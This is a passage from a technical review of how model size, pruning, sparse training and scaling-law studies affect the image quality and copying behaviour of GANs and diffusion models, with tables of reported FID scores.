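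On CIFAR-10 this gave an FID of 7.29, about the same as the single ticket with half its channels removed, and training was 5.8 times as fast as for the dense DDPM. The speed-up counts only the training time of the slowest subnetwork, so it assumes enough hardware to train all three at once. The stated average of 7.2 million parameters weights each subnetwork by how often it runs, but all three must be stored.

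Even the noisiest steps, which are the easiest, need some capacity. Raising their pruning rate from 80% to 90% of channels, with the other two rates held at 30% and 40%, worsened FID from 7.48 to 17.61. A diffusion model may therefore look heavily oversized when averaged over all its steps, even though the steps that determine image quality use most of the network.

### Diffusion transformers

Since these studies, many of the largest diffusion models have replaced the U-Net with a transformer. Researchers prune diffusion transformers mostly to reduce the compute needed to run a finished model. *TinyFusion* (2024) removes half the layers of a trained model and fine-tunes the rest. After extra training that used 7% of the original compute, the FID was 2.86, about 0.4 worse than the model with twice as many layers. *Post-Training Pruning for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) removes weights after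 training, using a score designed for this architecture. *LoopPrune* (2026) prunes transformers that reuse the same block several times, and its review of earlier work describes methods that score trained weights, reconstruct them, or learn a mask with further training.

None of these methods resets the remaining weights to their initial or early values and trains again, so they can't show whether a small diffusion transformer could have learned if trained from the start. They do show that a trained one has more capacity than it needs. Nobody seems to have run the full lottery ticket experiment on a diffusion transformer, with random tickets and random pruning as controls. *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models* (2025) trains diffusion models that are sparse from the first step, so it doesn't address whether dense ones contain tickets.

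*Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) comes closest to providing a control with fresh weights for a large model. A pruned version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 2.1 that inherited its trained weights learned much faster than one with the same structure and random weights. This is a strong practical reason to start from an existing large model, but weak evidence that the large model was necessary, because it doesn't show how well the small model with random weights would perform after enough training.

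*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) did check for copying of training images after pruning. The researchers removed 20% of the attention heads, the parallel units within each transformer layer, from a diffusion transformer trained on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Copying fell whether they chose the heads with their own method or at random, but their method kept more of the variety in the images. The randomly pruned model still reproduced training images in about 67% of cases, so removing a fifth of the heads was far from enough to make a model trained on so little data generalise.

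## Sparse training with few images or without a dense network

The GAN tickets described so far came from dense networks trained on full datasets. Some researchers have repeated the search with a tenth of the images or fewer, where even the dense GAN trains badly. Others have replaced the search with pruning during a single training run, or have trained GANs and diffusion models that never hold all their weights at once. Training without ever holding all the weights tests most directly whether the dense network is necessary.

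### Why GANs fail on small datasets

The discriminator is a classifier, and with few real images it can memorise them. It then labels all other images as fake, including realistic new ones, so the generator gets little useful information about how to improve.

In *Data-Efficient GAN Training Beyond (Just) Augmentations*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained an SNGAN on 5,000 images, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The discriminator soon recognised nearly all generated images as fake, whereas a well-matched one would be right about half the time. The FID was 44.22, compared with 15.69 for the full training set.

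High accuracy on generated images could also mean that the discriminator is simply much better than the generator. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Balanced Training for Sparse GANs*, describe a more specific measure, which comes from a training method called ADA:

r = (E[D(training images)] − E[D(held-out images)]) / (E[D(training images)] − E[D(generated images)])

The value of r is 0 if the discriminator scores held-out real images like training images, and 1 if it scores them like generated images. With average scores of 2 for training images, −1 for held-out images and −2 for generated images, r is 3/4, which indicates severe overfitting.

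The usual remedy is augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops or recolours images. If only the real images are altered, the generator learns to produce altered images. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), both real and generated images therefore need augmentation when training both the generator and the discriminator. DiffAugment does this.

### Tickets from a small dataset

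Chen, Cheng and colleagues reasoned that finding which weights matter should take less data than training them well. They ran iterative magnitude pruning on both networks using only the small dataset, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values without late rewinding. They then trained the resulting ticket on the same images with augmentation. Augmentation during the search made no visible difference.

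They combined DiffAugment with their own method, AdvAug, which alters the network's internal features instead of its images. At each step, AdvAug finds a small change to the features that makes the loss worse, then trains the network to do well despite it. AdvAug worked best on the generator's first layer and the discriminator's last.

These are BigGAN's FID scores, measured against held-out images. BigGAN generates images of a requested class. The tickets are 67% or 87% sparse.

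| Dataset | Training images used | Dense | Ticket | Dense, both augmentations | Ticket, both augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 8.57 | 8.26 | 7.70 | 8.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 17.38 | 16.03 | 12.19 | 12.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 26.44 | 25.41 | 14.40 | 14.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 11.83 | 11.73 | 8.96 | 10.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 22.13 | 21.05 | 17.94 | 17.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 36.58 | 30.96 | 23.94 | 22.37 |

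The ticket always beat the dense GAN without augmentation, but augmentation shrank its lead on small datasets and put the dense GAN ahead on the full datasets. On 10% of CIFAR-10, pruning lowered FID by one point and DiffAugment lowered it by twelve, although the DiffAugment runs also trained for twice as many steps. Most of the dense GAN's poor performance with few images therefore comes from overfitting, which augmentation can reduce without removing any weights.

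The results on Tiny ImageNet show more clearly that the best size depends on the amount of data. These BigGANs trained without augmentation:

| Training images used | Dense | 36% sparse | 67% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.54 | 20.54 | 26.37 |
| 20% | 59.77 | 59.56 | 59.02 |
| 10% | 84.53 | 75.76 | 73.23 |

Removing two thirds of the weights worsened FID by nearly five points when the GAN was trained on all the images, but improved it by eleven points when it was trained on a tenth of them. This is good evidence that a GAN can be too large for its dataset. But pruning shrank both networks, so we can't tell whether the gain came from the smaller generator or from a discriminator with less capacity to memorise. On a quarter of ImageNet, a ticket with 36% sparsity had an FID of 24.03, compared with 25.37 for the dense BigGAN, so tickets also exist in a GAN much larger than those in the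 first studies.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 for training, iterative pruning found better SNGAN tickets than random pruning, one-shot pruning or a method that removes channels, especially at sparsities of about 49% and above. That comparison varied the mask but not the starting weights, so it doesn't show whether the original weights mattered.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues also trained StyleGAN2 on small datasets, including one of 100 photographs of Barack Obama. On those photographs, a ticket with 49% sparsity lowered FID from the dense network's 89.18 to 73.92. With augmentation, the dense network scored 54.11 and the ticket 52.86. But FID here compared the generated images with the training photographs, so the scores are not evidence that the tickets produce new images.

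### Pruning and regrowing within one run

A ticket found this way needs little data but still takes many training runs to find. Saxena, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RG-GAN*, compare tickets with two methods of their own that prune during a single run. The earlier one, Re-GAN, works as follows:

1. Train the dense GAN for a warm-up period.
2. Remove the smallest weights, usually 10% of them, and continue training. Pruning only the generator worked best.
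3. Restore the removed connections with weights of zero, and train the dense network at a tenth of the usual learning rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Regrowth can restore a connection that was pruned too early, whereas iterative magnitude pruning never restores one. Re-GAN avoids the compute-heavy search but still needs the dense network, because the network is usually missing at most a tenth of its weights and becomes dense again in every cycle.

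RG-GAN, the newer method, also starts dense but learns how much to prune. Each row of a layer's weight matrix has its own threshold t, and the network uses only the weights in that row whose magnitude exceeds t. Training adjusts both the weights and the thresholds, and a penalty of exp(−t) pushes the thresholds up, which removes more weights. A removed weight can return if the threshold later falls below its stored magnitude.

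RG-GAN also has a second kind of regrowth. During training, it regularly checks whether the current FID is worse than a weighted average over the last five epochs. If it is, all the removed weights return with their old values, and the GAN trains as a dense network until FID improves. Because FID is used both to control training and to evaluate the result, the scores could make the method look better than it is if both uses compare against the same images.

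Saxena and colleagues compared the methods on an SNGAN trained on all of CIFAR-10:

| Method | FID | Training operations (× 10¹⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 17.74 | 1.35 |
| Ticket, 20% sparse | 18.96 | 2.60 |
| Ticket, 46% sparse | 18.22 | 3.46 |
| Re-GAN | 17.87 | 1.03 |
| RG-GAN, sparse version | 15.64 | 1.06 |
| RG-GAN, dense version | 17.24 | 1.21 |

In the original tests of Re-GAN, the dense SNGAN had an FID of 20.12, which made both Re-GAN and the tickets look better than the dense network. The dense network in this table was shown 40 million real images during training instead of 30 million, and neither Re-GAN nor the tickets beat it. Much of Re-GAN's original advantage on this model therefore came from a weak baseline. RG-GAN's sparse version still beats the dense network by about two FID points.

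Like tickets, Re-GAN and RG-GAN help more when data are scarce. On all of CIFAR-10, a dense StyleGAN2 had an FID of 13.19, Re-GAN 12.16 and RG-GAN 11.97. With a tenth of the images, the scores were 36.45, 32.91 and 31.69. On FFHQ, a set of high-resolution face photographs, RG-GAN improved FID from 4.35 to 4.12 with 70,000 images and from 40.24 to 32.48 with 1,000.

Pruning again helps much less when the training images are augmented. On the 100 photographs of Obama, RG-GAN lowered StyleGAN2's FID by 15.6 points without DiffAugment and by 1.5 points with it. Pruning and augmentation seem to be partly interchangeable ways of preventing overfitting.

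### Sparse from the first step

Sparse-to-sparse training removes most of a network's weights before training and keeps the number of remaining weights fixed. Static sparse training keeps the same connections throughout, while dynamic sparse training periodically replaces some of them with others.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Be So Dense*, applied this to GANs with a method called STU-GAN:

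1. Choose a sparsity for each network and remove connections at random, taking a larger share from large layers than from small ones.
2. Train both networks as usual for 500 or 1,000 steps.
3. Remove a share of the generator's weights, at first half of them, starting with the smallest.
4. Add the same number of new connections, with weights of zero, where the gradient of the loss is largest.
5. Return to step 2.

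The rule for step 1 makes a layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 input and 64 output channels about eight times as dense as one with 512 input and 512 output channels.

Step 4 needs the gradients of missing connections, so the computer calculates gradients for the full dense generator at every swap, although it doesn't store or train the missing weights. The savings are also mostly theoretical on ordinary hardware, which can't skip zeros.

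On CIFAR-10, Liu, Tian and colleagues trained a BigGAN with an 80% sparse generator and a 70% sparse discriminator. Its FID was 8.57, compared with 8.62 for the dense BigGAN, and its training used 27% as many operations as the dense model's. Tickets with the same generator sparsity had an FID of 9.06 and took more than four times as many operations as dense training.

SNGAN gave worse results, scoring 16.04 with the same sparsities, compared with 14.01 for the dense network. Liu, Tian and colleagues suggest that SNGAN's discriminator is already narrow compared with its generator, so pruning it makes the two networks more unequal.

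### A sparse generator against a strong discriminator

For practical use, the ideal result would be a very sparse generator, even if the discriminator stayed dense. But a weak generator learns badly from a strong opponent, as this comparison for a BigGAN with a 95% sparse generator shows:

| Discriminator sparsity | FID, fixed connections | FID, moving connections |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15.46 | 13.27 |
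| 50% | 18.70 | 13.47 |
| 0% (dense) | 22.5 | 12.5 |

When the generator's connections were fixed, every increase in the discriminator's strength made the images worse. When the generator could replace its connections, FID hardly depended on the discriminator's sparsity. No version came close to the dense BigGAN's FID of 8.62.

Moving the discriminator's connections as well as the generator's brought no further gain, and moving only the discriminator's made FID much worse. This fits the idea that moving connections increases a network's effective capacity, which helps if the network is the weaker of the two and hurts if it is the stronger.

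Wang and colleagues found that a discriminator can also be too weak. With only 10% of its weights, training often collapsed, and FID fell at first and then rose. They measure the balance between the networks with a balance ratio. Suppose D(real) is the average score for real images, and D(before) and D(after) are the average scores for generated images before and after one update of the generator. Then

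balance ratio = (D(after) − D(before)) / (D(real) − D(before))

If real images score 1 and generated ones move from −1 to −0.2, the ratio is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, so the update closed 40% of the gap. Wang and colleagues give rough limits of 30%, below which the generator is too weak, and 80%, above which the discriminator is too weak for the generator to learn from it. In the collapsing runs, the ratio rose and then swung wildly.

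They also found that moving the generator's connections helps reliably only if the discriminator is strong enough. A generator that is already ahead doesn't benefit from more capacity. Their own method, ADAPT, moves the generator's connections and adds or removes discriminator weights to keep the ratio between 0.45 and 0.55. The table compares it with sparse generators that train against a dense discriminator:

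| Model and dataset | Generator sparsity | Fixed connections | Moving connections | ADAPT | Dense GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 26.79 | 17.02 | 14.19 | 10.74 |
| SNGAN, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 11.91 | 11.35 | 10.60 | 10.74 |
| BigGAN, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 23.48 | 10.58 | 10.19 | 8.11 |
| BigGAN, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 8.64 | 8.33 | 8.22 | 8.11 |
| BigGAN, Tiny ImageNet | 90% | 31.44 | 21.14 | 19.42 | 15.43 |
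| BigGAN, Tiny ImageNet | 50% | 18.00 | 16.30 | 14.15 | 15.43 |

A generator with half its weights can match or nearly match the dense GAN when the discriminator suits it. At 90% sparsity, ADAPT was two to four points worse than the dense GAN. Liu, Tian and colleagues' result at 80% sparsity also looks weaker beside ADAPT's. ADAPT reached almost the same FID on CIFAR-10 at that sparsity (8.56), but its dense BigGAN baseline was better (8.11).

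Baselines differ even more for SNGAN. The dense network's FID on CIFAR-10 is 10.74 for Wang and colleagues, 14.01 for Liu, Tian and colleagues, 15.69 for Chen, Cheng and colleagues, and 17.74 for Saxena and colleagues. A sparse GAN that beats its own baseline may therefore be worse than another study's dense network, and the percentages of removable weights aren't comparable across studies.

### Weights present and weights explored

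Dynamic sparse training uses more of the dense network than its sparsity suggests. Suppose a layer has 1,000 possible connections and is 95% sparse, so 50 are present. If each swap replaces 25 of them with connections that haven't been used before, the layer will have used 550 after 20 swaps, with never more than 50 present at once. Liu, Tian and colleagues describe a successful run as one that activates nearly all the dense network's parameters at some point during training.

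They call this in-time over-parameterisation. The idea comes from earlier work on classifiers, which found that sparse training performs better when it explores more weights in total. To test it on GANs, they trained for five times as many steps while swapping connections at the same interval, so the generator explored more connections. FID improved in every case. For SNGAN with a 95% sparse generator, it fell from 22.34 to 18.44. But the experiment didn't include fixed connections trained for equally long, so longer training might have helped by itself.

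The comparison between fixed and moving connections is stronger evidence that exploration matters, because both networks have the same number of weights and the same training time. The benefit of moving connections is large at 90% sparsity and small at 50%.

These experiments mainly address whether a smaller network can be trained. A sparse GAN can learn from random weights without a dense one ever being trained, so the full set of weights never has to be present at once. But this doesn't show that the final sparse network could have learned alone from the start, because training also searched the dense network's connections to find it. The results are based on FID, so they don't settle whether size improves generalisation.

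Sparse networks also keep the dense network's width. On ImageNet, Liu, Tian and colleagues measured an FID of 9.81 for a dense BigGAN and 13.56 for a dense one with half the filters. A full-width BigGAN with a 60% sparse generator and a 50% sparse discriminator scored 9.68. With a 90% sparse generator, it scored 13.39, about the same as the narrow model. The comparison may be uneven, because halving the filters normally leaves about a quarter of the weights, while Liu, Tian and colleagues list the narrow model as having half. Still, it agrees with Bebchuk and Shavit's finding that spreading the same number of weights over more units raised accuracy in tiny networks.

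### Diffusion models with sparse weights from the start

Diffusion models are a simpler test of sparse training than GANs because they have no discriminator to keep in balance with the generator. *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models* compares dense networks on six datasets with three kinds of sparse network. One keeps a fixed random mask, and the other two change their connections during training, regrowing them either by gradient or at random. The image models have 274 million weights and denoise compressed codes, and the network that does the compression stays dense. The sketch and handwriting models are recurrent networks that generate pen strokes.

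The table gives each method's best FID, with the standard deviation over repeated runs. The moving connections replaced half their weights at each swap.

| Dataset | Weights in dense model | Dense | Fixed random mask (sparsity) | Moving connections (sparsity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ faces | 274 million | 32.74 ± 3.68 | 33.19 ± 2.39 (50%) | 32.12 ± 3.10 (25%) |
| LSUN bedrooms | 274 million | 31.09 ± 12.42 | 28.79 ± 12.65 (25%) | 28.20 ± 7.64 (25%) |
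| Imagenette photographs | 274 million | 123.42 ± 4.25 | 119.92 ± 5.94 (10%) | 117.32 ± 8.52 (25%) |
| QuickDraw sketches | 736,000 | 29.78 ± 0.59 | 29.39 ± 0.24 (25%) | 29.38 ± 0.27 (10%) |
| KanjiVG characters | 417,000 | 21.10 ± 0.25 | 22.36 ± 0.87 (50%) | 21.14 ± 0.71 (25%) |
| VMNIST digits | 65,000 | 44.21 ± 0.62 | 47.29 ± 1.96 (25%) | 46.00 ± 1.71 (10%) |

On the three photograph datasets, scores vary more between runs than between methods, so the sparse models' wins mean little. Removing a quarter to half of the weights did no visible damage to the CelebA-HQ model, though all the image models failed on that dataset at 90% sparsity. A fixed random mask never tries other connections during training, so its score on CelebA-HQ is cleaner evidence that a model with fewer weights can train without a dense network than any GAN result is.

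Sparsity harmed the smallest network, the one for VMNIST, the most. On QuickDraw, a network with 90% of its weights removed had an FID of 29.45, slightly better than the dense network's. When the experimenters repeated this with a narrower network (96 units per layer instead of 128), FID got worse as sparsity rose, which suggests that the original network was larger than the task required.

Moving connections also required changing fewer weights at a time than in GANs. Above 50% sparsity, fixed masks beat moving connections on the image datasets when half the weights changed at each swap, but moving connections were better when only 5% changed, possibly because replacing half of a very sparse network destroys more learning than the new connections can recover.

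The image models trained on only about 10,000 to 12,500 pictures for 150 epochs. On the full ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, a model with half its weights removed and connections regrown at random scored 77.39, worse than the dense model's 63.95 (lower is better). When the models generated images of a requested class, the sparse model scored 20.33 and the dense model 17.33. A large network may be easier to prune when there is little data to learn, as with the BigGAN tickets on Tiny ImageNet, but the experiments didn't include different shares of ImageNet, and other settings might have narrowed the gap.

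## Experiments that change the size of the whole model

Pruning and sparse training keep the layout of a large network but leave out some of its connections. A more direct test of whether size matters is to train the same model at several sizes, each with all its connections, and compare the images they generate. The common remark that larger models are not always better comes from these experiments and covers several separate findings.

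### Wider DCGANs and ResNet GANs

Balaji and colleagues trained two GAN designs, DCGAN and a GAN built from ResNet blocks, on CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 pixel CelebA faces. The number k sets how many filters each layer has. They used the same k for the generator and the discriminator, trained five GANs at each value of k, and measured FID after training converged.

Narrow GANs had poor FID scores, which improved steadily as the width k grew. The improvement stopped at about k = 64 for DCGAN and k = 128 for the ResNet GAN, the standard widths for each. The models varied widely in size, since a DCGAN with k = 128 has roughly 250 times as many weights as one with k = 8.

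Wider GANs could have improved by fitting the training images more closely, so Balaji and colleagues measured FID against both the training images and a held-out set. The held-out score was always worse, but the gap did not grow with k. On CIFAR-10, Neural Net Divergence, the stricter test for copying, fell as the GANs got wider, and most of the GANs scored better than a copy of the training set. These results are good evidence that the wide GANs were not simply copying, though the experiments used small images and GANs that are small by current standards.

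Wide GANs also needed fewer training steps to reach a good FID, and their scores fluctuated less during training. Balaji and colleagues link this to their convergence theorem for very simple GANs.

The exception was a GAN made of fully connected layers and trained on MNIST digits. Its FID improved up to a width of 1,024 units, then worsened slightly at 2,048. Balaji and colleagues suggest that poorer generalisation outweighed the benefits of size in the widest GAN. A change this small could have other causes, including a learning rate that suited the narrower networks better.

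At moderate widths, narrow GANs may have scored poorly because they were harder to train, rather than because they had too few weights to represent good images, since sparse DCGANs with a third of the usual weights had matched dense ones. Changing the width alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Width and depth in BigGAN

Before that study, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced BigGAN in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* and tested larger GANs on ImageNet. They raised the number of filters per layer by 50%, which increased the combined size of the generator and discriminator from 71 million to 158 million parameters. Average FID over eight runs fell from 10.48 to 8.51.

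The wider GAN was also less stable. BigGAN's training on ImageNet eventually collapsed at both widths, after about 371,000 steps for the narrower GAN and about 165,000 for the wider one. Image quality dropped from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps, so Brock and colleagues kept the last version from before the collapse.

This seems to contradict Balaji and colleagues' finding that width makes training steadier. The two studies differ in many ways, including the dataset and the batch size (64 images versus 2,048). Balaji and colleagues also used a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply. When Brock and colleagues added a similar penalty to BigGAN, the collapses stopped, but the Inception Score fell by 45%. Wide GANs may therefore train steadily only with such constraints.

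Making the network deeper gave mixed results. Adding a second block after every existing one made the images worse. Brock and colleagues then designed BigGAN-deep, which has four times as many layers but narrows the signal inside each block before applying the most compute-heavy filters. At 128 × 128 pixels, it had about 85 million parameters, compared with 158 million for the original BigGAN, and FID improved from 8.7 to 5.7. BigGAN-deep also differs in other parts of its design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. It does show that a GAN can improve while its parameter count nearly halves, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's size.

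Brock and colleagues also compared widths on 292 million photographs from JFT-300M, a Google dataset more than two hundred times the size of ImageNet:

| Filter multiplier | Parameters | FID on JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99 million | 23.48 |
| 96 | 208 million | 18.84 |
| 128 | 356 million | 13.75 |

On ImageNet, increasing the width to 128 didn't help. FID scores on ImageNet and JFT-300M aren't comparable because they rely on different classifiers to describe the images. Training on JFT-300M also stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. Both results suggest that a GAN's useful width depends on how much data it is trained on.

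Part of the reason may be that the discriminator memorises its training images. On ImageNet, BigGAN's discriminator classified over 98% of training images correctly but only 50–55% of held-out ones, which is close to chance. However, Brock and colleagues found that a smaller discriminator made training worse, which suggests that memorisation isn't the whole problem.

### Latent diffusion models from 39 million to 5 billion parameters

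In *Bigger is not Always Better*, Mei, Tu and colleagues (2024) trained a family of text-to-image models at Google. They started from the design of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose denoising U-Net has 866 million parameters, and varied only the number of filters. They trained every model for 500,000 steps on about 600 million captioned images, with the same batch size and learning rate.

Whether the title's claim holds depends on what the comparison keeps equal. When every model took 50 steps to generate an image, FID (lower is better) fell from 23.76 with 223 million parameters to 20.98 with 2 billion and 20.14 with 5 billion. The images also looked better as size increased. But the gain was modest for a largest model whose steps each take about 17 times as much computation as those of the 223-million-parameter model.

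Mei and colleagues then compared the models using equal amounts of sampling compute, measured as compute per step times the number of steps. One unit is the compute for one step of the 866-million-parameter model. With three units, that model can take three steps, and an 83-million-parameter model can take about 23. The 5-billion-parameter model can't complete even one step, which takes 5.17 units. The 83-million-parameter model had the best FID at three units.

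Small models do better here because a diffusion model with very few steps makes poor images whatever its size, so extra steps help more than extra filters. Once the budget is large enough, larger models do better. The result held for two other sampling methods. It also held in part after distillation, which trains a model to do the work of many steps in a few. A distilled 866-million-parameter model did only about as well as the ordinary 83-million-parameter model at a budget of 7 to 8.

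Mei and colleagues' equal-compute comparison was fairer than many in how it handled guidance, the setting that controls how strongly the text prompt steers the image. The best guidance value changes with model size and number of steps, so they tried eight values for every combination and used the best one.

They also fine-tuned the models for super-resolution, which adds detail to a low-resolution photograph. Small models were more efficient up to about 20 steps, and large ones beyond that. Extra fine-tuning did not bring the small models to the FID of the large ones. The experiments therefore show that a small model can be more efficient, but not that the large model has learned less. They rely on FID without human raters and cover only one family of U-Nets.

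### Learning rates that suit only one size

Training models of different sizes with the same settings usually favours one size. Each unit adds up contributions from all the units in the previous layer, and the Adam optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.001, one step can change the output of a unit by up to 0.1 if it has 100 inputs of size 1, and by up to 0.4 if it has 400. A wider network therefore changes faster, and can become unstable at a learning rate that works for a narrow one.

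Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, corrected for this when they built GANs from transformers in four sizes, from S (small) to XL (extra-large). Their GANs work on compressed codes of ImageNet images, as latent diffusion models do. They set the learning rate η by width:

η = η_base × C_base / C_model

C_base is the width of the model used to tune the learning rate, and C_model is the width of the new model. If the new model is three times as wide as the first, it gets a third of the learning rate.

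With this rule, all four sizes trained stably, and larger models had lower FID for most of training. After 20 epochs, the smallest had an FID of 15.27 and the largest 4.02. When trained for 60 epochs, the largest model, with 602 million parameters, reached 2.18. The fitted curve implies that doubling total training compute lowers FID by about 27%, whether the compute goes to a larger model or longer training.

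Hyun and colleagues then swapped the learning rates of the two smallest sizes, S and B. B, the larger of the two, diverged, and S learned slowly. A researcher who used S's learning rate for both would have concluded that B couldn't be trained, and one who used B's for both would have overestimated the benefit of size.

Diffusion transformers have the same problem. In *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules that adjusts the learning rate, starting values and scale of each kind of weight to the network's width. For most weights, the learning rate falls as width rises, as in Hyun and colleagues' rule. Zheng and colleagues proved that the rules for ordinary transformers also apply to the main diffusion transformers, and tested the rules by training models of the same size with and without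 them.

One test used PixArt-α, a text-to-image model with 610 million parameters. Zheng and colleagues tried five learning rates on a version with 40 million parameters and transferred the best one to the full model. The search took 5.5% of the compute of one full training run. Both versions of the full model trained on the same 11 million images, and these are their FID scores on photographs from the COCO dataset:

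| Epochs of training | Original settings | Settings transferred with μP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.58 | 29.68 |
| 20 | 30.13 | 29.05 |
| 30 | 37.61 | 25.84 |

With the original settings, FID got much worse between epochs 20 and 30. A model of the same size kept improving with better settings, so the decline does not show that the model was too large for its dataset. By epoch 30, the two models' FIDs differed by almost 12 points. In Mei and colleagues' family of models, the difference between 223 million and 5 billion parameters was under 4 points, although the training data and sampling settings differ too much for an exact comparison. Mei and colleagues used one learning rate for networks whose widths differed by a factor of twelve, so their results at equal numbers of training steps may understate or overstate the effect of size.

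Careful manual tuning can close most of such a gap. Zheng and colleagues compared an 18-billion-parameter model that used transferred settings with a baseline that experts had tuned using about five times the compute of a full training run. Human raters judged that the baseline's images matched the prompts on 70.3% of checks, against 71.5% for the model with transferred settings. The original DiT-XL/2, a widely used diffusion transformer, had more room to improve, since it needed 7 million steps to reach an FID that the μP version slightly beat in 2.4 million.

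Batch size matters as well as the learning rate. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studied models that generate text by a similar process, found that the best batch size depended on the amount of training data and needed tuning at each scale. For video, *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found that predictions of the best model size were inaccurate when the batch size and learning rate stayed fixed.

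### Model size and the training budget

A larger model takes more computation per training image, so with a fixed compute budget it trains on less data. Scaling laws describe this trade-off. *Chimera* (2026), a study of image and video models, treats the training loss as the sum of three parts: a floor that no model can get below, a penalty that shrinks as the model grows, and a penalty that shrinks as the data grow. Past some size, training on less data raises the loss more than the extra parameters lower it.

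Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Abra*, located this point for text-to-image transformers with 60 million to 2 billion parameters. They used μP to apply one learning rate to all the sizes, after checking on the three smallest models that the rate transferred. They count data in tokens, the small patches the transformer divides an image into. A 512 × 512 image has 1,024 tokens.

For a given compute budget, training on about 200 image tokens per parameter worked best, ten times the usual figure for language models. A model with 2 billion parameters should therefore train on about 400 billion tokens, or about 390 million images. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so doubling the model's size at a fixed budget halves the data and cuts the tokens per parameter from 200 to 50.

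A model trained on twice the best number of tokens per parameter had a loss less than 0.5% above the best available for the same compute, but loss rose steeply for models trained on too little data for their size. Chickering and colleagues therefore advise choosing the smaller model when in doubt. They also conclude that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so with four times the compute, both should double. An earlier study, with less compute, had recommended growing the model faster than the data.

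The best model size also depends on the measure. Chickering and colleagues found that the data had to grow much faster than the model to optimise FID, but the model had to grow faster than the data to optimise CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. They retuned the guidance setting for each model and each measure, so it can't explain the difference.

### What "larger is not always better" can mean

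These studies support five different claims, each with a different remedy:

| Claim | Main evidence | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality levels off | Balaji and colleagues' GANs above 64 or 128 filters | More data, retuned settings or a more sensitive measure |
| The larger model loses at equal cost | Mei and colleagues for generating images, Chickering and colleagues for training | A larger budget |
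| A GAN's two networks fall out of balance | Balaji and colleagues' GANs with only one network widened | Changing both networks together |
| The training settings suit another size | Hyun and colleagues' swapped learning rates, Zheng and colleagues' retuned models | Adjusting the settings to the width |
| There are too few data | Brock and colleagues' widest GAN, which helped on JFT-300M but not on ImageNet | More training images |

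FID can level off as a model grows because of a limit in the measure itself. Even two sets of real photographs don't have an FID of zero, because each is only a sample. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) compared pairs of sets of 8,192 real images and got an FID of 5.33 on ImageNet and 3.92 on CIFAR-10. A model that scores close to these values with that many images can barely improve its FID, however large it becomes. Using more images lowers this floor, which is how Hyun and colleagues could report 2.18 from 50,000. Balaji and colleagues' GANs probably levelled off for other reasons, since GANs of that kind usually score well above such a floor.

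Studies disagree about whether the generator and discriminator should be similar in size. Balaji and colleagues also varied the width of one network while keeping the other at its standard width. Widening the narrow network improved FID until it reached the standard width, and widening it further made FID slightly worse. They recommend networks of comparable size. Hyun and colleagues also scaled the two networks separately, but found that enlarging either one improved FID and that enlarging the discriminator helped more. They argue that the generator learns only through the discriminator's feedback, so a better discriminator helps it learn more. The two studies used very different architectures, and only Hyun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate to the width. Some of the apparent imbalance may therefore come from a learning rate that is too high for the wider network.

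A large model can have too little data for two reasons. In Chickering and colleagues' experiments, the compute budget runs out before the model has trained on all the available images. In Brock and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the dataset is too small, so the discriminator sees the same images repeatedly. More compute solves the first problem but can make the second worse.

No comparison can change only a model's size. If the learning rate, batch size and number of steps stay fixed, they suit some sizes better than others. If the researcher retunes them for each size, the models differ in more than size, but each has a fair chance to perform well. Retuning makes the comparison more informative, provided that each size gets a similar amount of tuning and the researcher reports whether the models had equal steps, equal data or equal compute.

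Balaji and colleagues used one set of training settings for all their DCGANs and ResNet GANs, including a learning rate of 0.0001 for DCGAN. These settings were common for GANs of standard width, and FID levelled off at exactly that width. Engineers may have chosen that width because quality stops improving there, but the plateau may also occur because the settings suit that width. By Hyun and colleagues' rule, a DCGAN with 8 filters should have a learning rate eight times that of one with 64. The wider GANs may therefore have done better partly because the narrow ones learned too slowly.

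## Model size and the copying of training images

Most of the experiments on model size use FID to measure image quality, and a model can improve its FID by copying its training set. For GANs, Neural Net Divergence provided some evidence that the wide models weren't copying. Diffusion models need a separate check, because the exact solution to their training problem produces only copies of training images. If larger networks come closer to that solution, a diffusion model can be too large for its dataset.

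### Why a perfect denoiser copies

During training, the network receives a noisy image y = x + σε, where x is a training image, ε is Gaussian noise and σ sets the noise level. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because x = y − σε. Let f(y) be the network's estimate of x, and let the loss be the squared error ‖x − f(y)‖².

Many training images could have produced the same y, and the network can't tell which one did. Let m(y) be the average of these candidates, each weighted by its probability given y. The expected loss at y is then

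E[‖x − f(y)‖² | y] = E[‖x − m(y)‖² | y] + ‖m(y) − f(y)‖²

The cross term is zero because x − m(y) averages to zero. The network can't change how widely the candidates spread around their average, so it does best by outputting that average, f(y) = m(y).

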